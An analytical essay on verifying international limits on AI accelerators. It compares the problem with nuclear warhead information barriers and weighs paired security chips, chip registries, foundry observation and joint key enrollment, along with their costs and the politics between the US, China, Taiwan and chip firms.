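Nuclear experts have faced a similar problem since the late 1980s. Before a state dismantles a warhead, inspectors want to measure its radiation to confirm that it is real, but the full measurement would reveal how the warhead is built. The experts designed information barriers, devices that take the measurement and show only a pass or a fail. The state must be sure that the device doesn't leak secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that it doesn't pass fakes. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) explains that if the state builds the device, it could design one "that always gives you a green light".

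In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) found that no such device had won wide acceptance after about thirty years of work. They argue that most designers praised simplicity but used fairly complex hardware or software. One system for a project between the United States, Russia and the IAEA had five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP.

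Kütt and Glaser built a warhead detector from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, a 1970s design, has 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped the whole circuit from photographs. Nobody making the chip then could have planned a backdoor for a detector that didn't exist yet. The team added two circuit boards and about 4,000 bytes of software. The machine counts 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes, sorts them into 12 energy ranges, and scores the totals against those from a reference object. In 150 measurements of a matching object and 150 of a slightly different one, the two sets of scores were clearly distinct.

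This was a laboratory prototype with weak radiation sources, and Kütt and Glaser had not yet worked out how to confirm that a given 6502 was genuine. They suggested X-raying the chips or proving their age. Both methods are realistic for a chip with so few transistors, and the circuit that compares two security chips could be just as simple. Both would be much harder to use on an accelerator with 80 billion transistors.

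Cankaya quotes a statement that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system" and attributes it to a review. The linked source is a research article, *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016). It proposes a way to protect warhead secrets without electronics or software, so Kemp and colleagues had some reason to stress the weaknesses of electronics. But Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reach much the same view in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, where they describe the authentication of inspection equipment as an open problem in arms control.

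In practice, states have accepted only very basic equipment. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. They had to send the equipment to the host 30 days ahead. The host could examine it for eight hours and partly disassemble it, and stored it between inspections.

In an example from Vavrek and colleagues, a host with such access knows that the inspection will be on a Friday between 2 and 3 p.m., so it alters the software to count 10% of the gamma rays twice during that hour. It could then present a warhead with a tenth of its nuclear material missing. To catch this, inspectors run the detector with a secret series of random settings, including false dates and times, before they hand it over and again after they get it back. If the responses differ, somebody has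 changed the detector. The method detected both kinds of tampering that the team tried. It would be less effective against a trojan in a security chip, because random tests would almost never include the long secret command that triggers it.

Some nuclear researchers now divide the trust between the parties instead. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, proposes that different parties supply a detector's hardware and its firmware. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines an American and a Russian hash function, so that a weakness in one country's standard wouldn't be enough to break the system. Others avoid electronics. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d’Errico, 2020), for example, describes a passive sensor.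 An accelerator needs electronics, so paired chips are the closer parallel.

### What a separate chip can't identify

Since paired security chips identify only the board, the inspected state could unsolder 10,000 accelerators, replace them with cheap parts and move the accelerators to an unlisted building. The security chips would still sign correctly because nobody had touched them. A seal shows at most that nobody has opened the box since it was sealed, so inspectors would have to check the contents first. Vavrek and colleagues also assume that a host can defeat most seals without detection.

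Cankaya's boundary records data, so it could miss the same theft. If 90,000 accelerators did all the declared work, the traffic would look normal even after the other 10,000 were stolen. Cankaya therefore makes physical security a condition of the whole system. Cameras, sensors or guards would track who enters a data center and which devices they touch. Sensors would also detect suspicious radio and sound signals, and the cabling and outer perimeter would need constant monitoring.

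Inspectors could also test for missing hardware without using any keys. Cankaya describes filling a group's memory with random data and then requesting pieces of it at unpredictable moments. Reading memory in the same server takes around 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server adds one to two microseconds. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group of 400 should hold 32 terabytes, which would take tens of minutes to fill. Cankaya acknowledges that nobody has shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's. A cheap substitute containing ordinary memory could also pass, so the inspectors would want to add a large calculation.

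Guards also have to watch the security chips and taps. Once the inspected state has been alone with a device overnight, inspectors can't be sure the device is still the one their side supplied. An identity key inside the accelerator's silicon moves with the accelerator, so it needs less protection from people who swap parts.

### When the two chips disagree

If paired chips give different outputs, the device locks down, but the mismatch doesn't show which chip was wrong or whether anyone cheated. Outputs can differ by accident if a cosmic ray flips a bit or two teams interpret the same specification differently. If each pair disagreed by accident once in 100 years, 100,000 accelerators would have 1,000 lockdowns a year, or nearly three a day.

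Either side could exploit this. The inspecting side could build its chips to fail occasionally, disabling a rival's accelerators and blaming faulty parts. The inspected state could cheat rarely enough for its violations to look like ordinary faults. One reader of Cankaya's paper raised a similar objection, that a patient cheat could teach inspectors to ignore false alarms. Cankaya agrees that deniable faults weaken deterrence and that treating every fault as a violation would wreck the agreement. The two sides would have to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate the rest, but Cankaya leaves the investigation to later work.

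Deliberate faults can also leak information. Each time the inspecting side's computer agrees or disagrees, its response can reveal one bit of the data it has received, so Cankaya would limit how many faults each side may have. A third chip would show which chip had given the wrong result, but not why. The laboratory could sometimes find the cause, because a small chip from an older factory is cheap to replace and feasible to image. A trojan in a stored copy of the chip's design would be strong evidence of cheating, but a bit that flipped once would leave nothing to find.

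### What accelerator identities would still add

Cankaya's system covers only the data centers that inspectors know about. Another reader pointed out that the two sides would at least need a chip-tracking method they both trusted, because a government and its companies could otherwise build a secret data center. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but treated it as a separate, more political problem.

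Identities would help with tracking. Aarne and Petrie want a registry partly so that inspectors can choose chips at random and check them for tampering, which requires knowing who owns each chip and preferably where it is. A registry would also help connect a violation to the responsible owner and reveal whether someone was stockpiling chips. Serial numbers could do some of this, but they are easy to duplicate. With identity keys, inspectors could follow an accelerator from enrollment to its rack and recognize it again after a repair or a sale.

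If inspectors found an accelerator in an undeclared building, they could use its key to determine whether it had gone missing from a declared data center or had never been in the register. Copied keys wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the original chip would still have its registered key. The inspectors could then go to the rack where that chip was supposed to be and see what was signing in its place. If the chip wasn't in the register, they would have reason to return to the factory and count wafers.

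## What would each arrangement cost, and who would accept it?

An agreement would probably combine several of the arrangements above, since each is incomplete. The table compares them by the four ways a producer can cheat: keeping copies of identity keys, making the keys predictable, certifying devices that aren't accelerators, and altering the hardware.

| Arrangement | Abuses it addresses | Main cost | Time to set up | Secrets exposed | Likely objectors |
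|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic production with sampling | Altered hardware, including circuits that make keys predictable | Microscope time | 1–2 years to equip and train laboratories | Layout of the security block and nearby wiring | The inspected state and its chip designer |
| Third-country production | Alterations by the foundry; also makes surplus chips easier to count | Dependence on a foreign supplier | Months for a chip already made there, 2–3 years for a redesigned one | Orders, wafer counts, layouts | China, the host government, the foundry's other customers |
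| Joint observation | False certificates, some altered hardware | Staff and any lost production | 1–2 years at an existing plant | Yields, perhaps recipes and test programs | The foundry and its host government |
| Enrollment run by inspectors, with joint keys | Copied keys, predictable keys, false certificates | Moving servers, changing the chip design | 2–3 years | Very few | Chip designers, data center operators |
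| A security chip from each side | All four, but identifies only the board | Two chips and an enclosure per accelerator | 1–3 years | Perhaps the data that passes through | Data center operators |

Major changes to a chip's design and manufacture typically take two to three years, according to CSIS. The other times are rough guesses and don't include negotiations or the wait for new chips to replace old ones. Ansari cites an estimate that monitoring functions built into accelerators would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

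### What 100,000 accelerators are worth

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the H100 and H200 sold for $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. It puts the GB300, a later NVIDIA accelerator from the Blackwell generation, at $38,000 to $49,000. The research firm Bernstein estimates that the newer Rubin costs about $55,000, according to a Chinese news report, Wallstreetcn's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (2026).

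Huawei's best accelerators are no longer cheap either. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the company was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) for the Ascend 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. At a round $40,000 each, the 100,000 accelerators in the example would be worth $4 billion.

These prices don't include the rest of the data center. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt data center for Rubin accelerators costs about $47 billion and holds 3,557 racks of 72, which works out to around $185,000 per accelerator. Dividing the cost of verification by this figure instead would give a percentage less than a third as large.

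### A price for checking them

The estimates below use round-number guesses for wages, laboratory rates and equipment prices, so they are good only for judging whether a cost is closer to 1% or 10%.

| What the two sides pay for | Assumptions | Cost | Share of $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling 100 chips | $40,000 per chip destroyed; $20,000 to remove its layers; 3,750 microscope hours per chip at $100 | $43.5 million | 1.1% |
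| Sampling 1,000 chips | The same rates | $435 million | 10.9% |
| Auditing a third-country foundry | 20 auditors for a year at $250,000 each; a sample of 100 chips | $48.5 million | 1.2% |
| Joint observation | 200 observers for a year at $250,000 each; $50 million of equipment | $100 million | 2.5% |
| Joint enrollment | 30 minutes per server of eight; six people per station at $120 an hour each; ten shielded stations at $1 million; a day's lost rent per accelerator at $3 an hour | $21.7 million | 0.5% |
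| A security chip from each side | $100 million to design the two chips; $1,000 per accelerator for both chips, the enclosure and installation | $200 million | 5% |

Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on keeping the cost of verification below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. On these assumptions, joint enrollment would cost less than 1%, and only the sample of 1,000 chips would exceed 10%. Enrollment plus a sample of 100 would cost about $65 million, or 1.6% of the hardware's cost. Adding a year of observation would raise that to 4.1%. The thresholds are Cankaya's own judgment, and Cankaya adds that it would make sense to pay enormous sums to avoid a catastrophe.

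Microscope time accounts for most of the cost of sampling. The 3,750-hour estimate is based on inspectors photographing 100 layers of a one-square-millimeter security block at the speed Puschner's team achieved. Photographing one whole H100 processor at that speed would cost about $305 million, nearly 8% of the value of all 100,000 accelerators. A microscope ten times as fast would cut the cost for 100 security blocks from $37.5 million to under $4 million. But if the two sides had to buy 100 microscopes for this job alone, at $1 million each, they would spend $100 million on the microscopes, plus the wages of the people operating them.

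The destroyed chips themselves would cost only $4 million for a sample of 100, and possibly less. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, so a manufacturer could replace 100 of them for about $640,000. But GB300 systems combine two accelerators and a general-purpose processor in one unit, so removing one chip for the laboratory might ruin the rest of the unit and raise the cost.

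The 200 observers would staff four posts at each of the five production steps in MIRI's draft treaty, with five people from each side at every post. Their cost barely depends on how many chips the plants make. If they watched the production of a million accelerators in a year, observation would cost $100 per accelerator, or 0.25% of its price. Stopping production would be much more expensive. TSMC's 2025 revenue was about $122 billion, so a dispute that halted all its plants for one day would delay or destroy about $330 million in sales.

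Joint enrollment takes less than four minutes per accelerator at the assumed pace. NVIDIA's latest racks hold four accelerators in each tray instead of eight in a server, which would double the number of sessions and add $4.5 million in wages. Liquid cooling would make the trays slower to move. Enrolling new accelerators before installation would be easier, provided they went straight from the enrollment room to the data center under guard.

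The estimate for paired security chips is the least certain. As an example, Aarne and Petrie put one set of security hardware at 5% of the accelerator's cost and two sets at 10%. They think that increase wouldn't make the idea unworkable, but 10% is at Cankaya's limit.

These figures exclude the cost of changing the accelerator's own design. Designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, according to CSIS, but companies pay that for each new generation anyway, and the security circuits would take up little space. Ansari describes a proposal to scatter 10,000 security blocks across a chip like the H100, where together they would use less than 1% of the area.

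If the extra design work and testing cost $100 million, NVIDIA would pay about $33 for each of the three million Blackwell accelerators it said it had shipped by October 2025. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, sold around 110,000 of its main accelerator in 2025 at about $8,500 each, by Epoch AI's estimate. The same work would cost it about $900 per chip, or 11% of the price. An agreement might have to subsidize small designers or give them a ready-made security block.

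### The cost of a new factory

Building a factory for the agreement would cost far more. In March 2025, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, for six chip plants, two packaging plants and a research center. That is up to $27.5 billion per chip plant, or almost seven times the value of the 100,000 accelerators. Rapidus in Japan has said it needs about 5 trillion yen, more than $30 billion, to reach volume production.

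These plants also take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, and the plant took more than four years to reach volume production. Intel announced two plants in Ohio in January 2022, and by 2025 it expected the first to start operating in 2030 or 2031.

A leading plant might make sense for a treaty that covered most of the world's production, though not for one that covered only 100,000 accelerators. A plant that processes 20,000 wafers a month could make about 4.3 million Blackwell-sized accelerators a year. This assumes that each wafer holds 60 processors, that 60% of them work (Epoch AI's central estimate for the B200), and that each accelerator uses two. Spread over five years of production, the plant's $27.5 billion cost would add about $1,300, or 3%, to the price of each accelerator. The treaty would also need watched sources of memory and packaging. For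 such a treaty, the four or five years of construction might be a bigger obstacle than the money.

Each side could make its 100,000 small security chips at an existing plant instead of building a new one. A wafer holds roughly 2,600 chips of 25 square millimeters, so each side would need about 40 wafers.

### Chips that are already in use

NVIDIA says it had shipped about seven million Hopper (the generation that includes the H100) and Blackwell accelerators outside China by October 2025. Huawei appears to have shipped another 1.25 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. All these chips got their identities under commercial arrangements, in which the customer trusts the maker.

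Finding most of the chips would be fairly easy. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on chip makers' records and any existing government registries. A small number of multinational companies own most data center accelerators, and export rules already require records. Governments could still make companies falsify the records, so Aarne and Petrie don't expect a census to rule out secret data centers. They think it could reduce the missing computing power to about the level of other minor sources, such as gaming chips, which they would probably exempt.

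Giving these accelerators joint keys would be harder, because few of them were built to accept such keys. Inspectors could still bring every server to an enrollment room, test that it contained real accelerators and record their existing public keys. This would expose false certificates but not copied keys. At the pace assumed above, 100 stations would take a little over two years to enroll seven million accelerators, and wages would cost about $315 million, or $45 per accelerator.

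Copied keys may be less of a worry in old chips than in new ones. To use a copy now, a producer must have kept the key or a secret that generates it, or be able to extract it from the finished chip. In 2023, a company had little reason to save identity keys for a treaty that nobody was negotiating, although an intelligence agency might have wanted them for something else. Producers would have an obvious motive to save keys once negotiations looked serious, so inspectors should be more suspicious of chips made during the talks than of those made earlier.

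Baker and colleagues note that states could attach some monitoring devices to existing hardware, outside the chip. Aarne and Petrie hope owners could send some old chips back to have security hardware added. Cankaya's cable taps would avoid the problem because they don't use the accelerators' keys.

The states could also tolerate weaker checks on old accelerators until newer ones made the old ones unimportant. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a dollar would buy nearly five times as much performance after four years. But old chips remain valuable when new ones are scarce. The price of Huawei's older Ascend 910C rose from around 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 by September.

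### What the two governments would gain and fear

The inspected state would presumably gain most from its rival accepting the same limits. It might also get to buy chips that it otherwise couldn't. In return, it would let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements it considers.

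An American government would probably be as suspicious of a Chinese device plugged into an American server as China was of the H20. Cankaya suggests that the inspected state could insist on teams of inspectors from different backgrounds who watch each other. This would help against an inspector who hid a transmitter, but not against a hidden circuit in the inspectors' equipment.

The inspecting side would get evidence that it couldn't collect with satellites. It would probably fear false reassurance most, since a state that trusted a register full of copied keys might be worse off than one with no register. It would also have to decide who inspects. Baker and colleagues note that an inspected state may find a third party easier to trust than its rival, but a third party could take longer to set up and wouldn't have a major power's intelligence services. They suggest a compromise in which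 a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

In most agreements each government would both inspect and be inspected, so it would have to accept any procedure it demanded. But the burden wouldn't be equal. The figures above suggest that far more advanced accelerators are outside China than inside it, so a rule that let inspectors open one chip in 1,000 would destroy more American chips than Chinese ones.

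### The host, the foundry and the chip designer

A host government might welcome a factory that both rivals needed, because each would have a reason to protect it. But the government would also have to admit foreign observers, and it might be blamed if someone found altered chips. Judging by its response to other demands, Taiwan would probably resist a plan to move production to a new, jointly watched factory elsewhere. In October 2025, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said Taiwan wouldn't agree to an American proposal to split chip production evenly between the two countries.

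The foundry risks the most from observers and would gain the least. TSMC lists customer trust among its core values, and its customers would want to know what the observers could see. But after the investigation into the chips TSMC made for a Huawei front company, a foundry might want a treaty body to confirm that its customers were legitimate.

The factory could offer some evidence without letting inspectors into its clean rooms. One person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Inspectors could ask for those records and interview the staff who signed them. A government that had ordered the change could also order staff to forge the records, but each person involved would be a potential whistleblower.

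Chip designers have already faced a smaller version of this choice. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would give them 180 days to add location checks. The government would then study further security features and could require them within two years. CSIS estimates that a firmware update for location checks would cost under $1 million, and that the 100 to 500 servers needed to run the checks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about 0.01% of the $102 billion NVIDIA made from AI computing products in its 2025 fiscal year.

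That is far below Cankaya's ideal of 1%, but NVIDIA, AMD and Intel have neither endorsed the bill nor openly opposed it. According to CSIS, they worry less about the technology's cost than about foreign customers seeing their chips as tools of American regulation. Several European governments have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet partly because of American control over its software. So a low price probably isn't enough to make chip designers accept a security feature. A feature both rivals had inspected might be easier to sell than one Washington had imposed, and NVIDIA could gain more reliable access to the Chinese market.

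In 2019 Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, said the company was willing to sign "no-spy agreements" with governments, including Britain's. Huawei would give up much less by signing such an agreement than by letting an American laboratory photograph its security block.

### Chip politics in 2026

American policy either bars the sale of advanced accelerators to China or, as with the H200, allows it on conditions. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that it was still unclear when China would allow H200 imports.

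China's campaign for domestic chips has made progress. Huawei had struggled to persuade large private companies to buy many of its Ascend 910Cs. But according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026), customer tests of the new Ascend 950PR went well, and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at one data center in Inner Mongolia, more than the whole stock in the example.

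This makes third-country production less attractive to Beijing every year, although China still depends on foreign suppliers in some areas. Since the United States tightened its controls on advanced memory in December 2024, Chinese chip makers have bought more of it on the gray market, typically at several times the price paid elsewhere. China might therefore be more interested in buying memory legally than in buying foreign accelerators. Legal memory sales would also give inspectors records to check.

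The two governments have also described international AI rules differently. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The same week, President Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons, so his administration did not oppose all international verification. Kratsios's statement seems to rule out an international body with its own inspectors in American data centers, but not necessarily a bilateral arrangement with China.

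China has called for more international governance of AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. But China's 2023 AI governance initiative also stresses national sovereignty and opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply of AI technology. An agreement that left the factory signing key with an American company would be hard to reconcile with that position. Neither government's statement covers chip inspections, and the talks planned after the May 2026 summit would be a natural place to raise them.

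Delay could make some of the options harder to use. Ansari warns that AI hardware is easier for states to control while a few companies dominate its production, and that this period may last only about as long as it takes to develop the necessary technology. If work on new security features began in 2027 and took as long as the upper end of Ansari's estimate, they wouldn't be widespread until 2035. Baker and colleagues report that grants in 2024 for the type of security processor Aarne and Petrie propose came to only $4.1 million, about the price of 100 accelerators.
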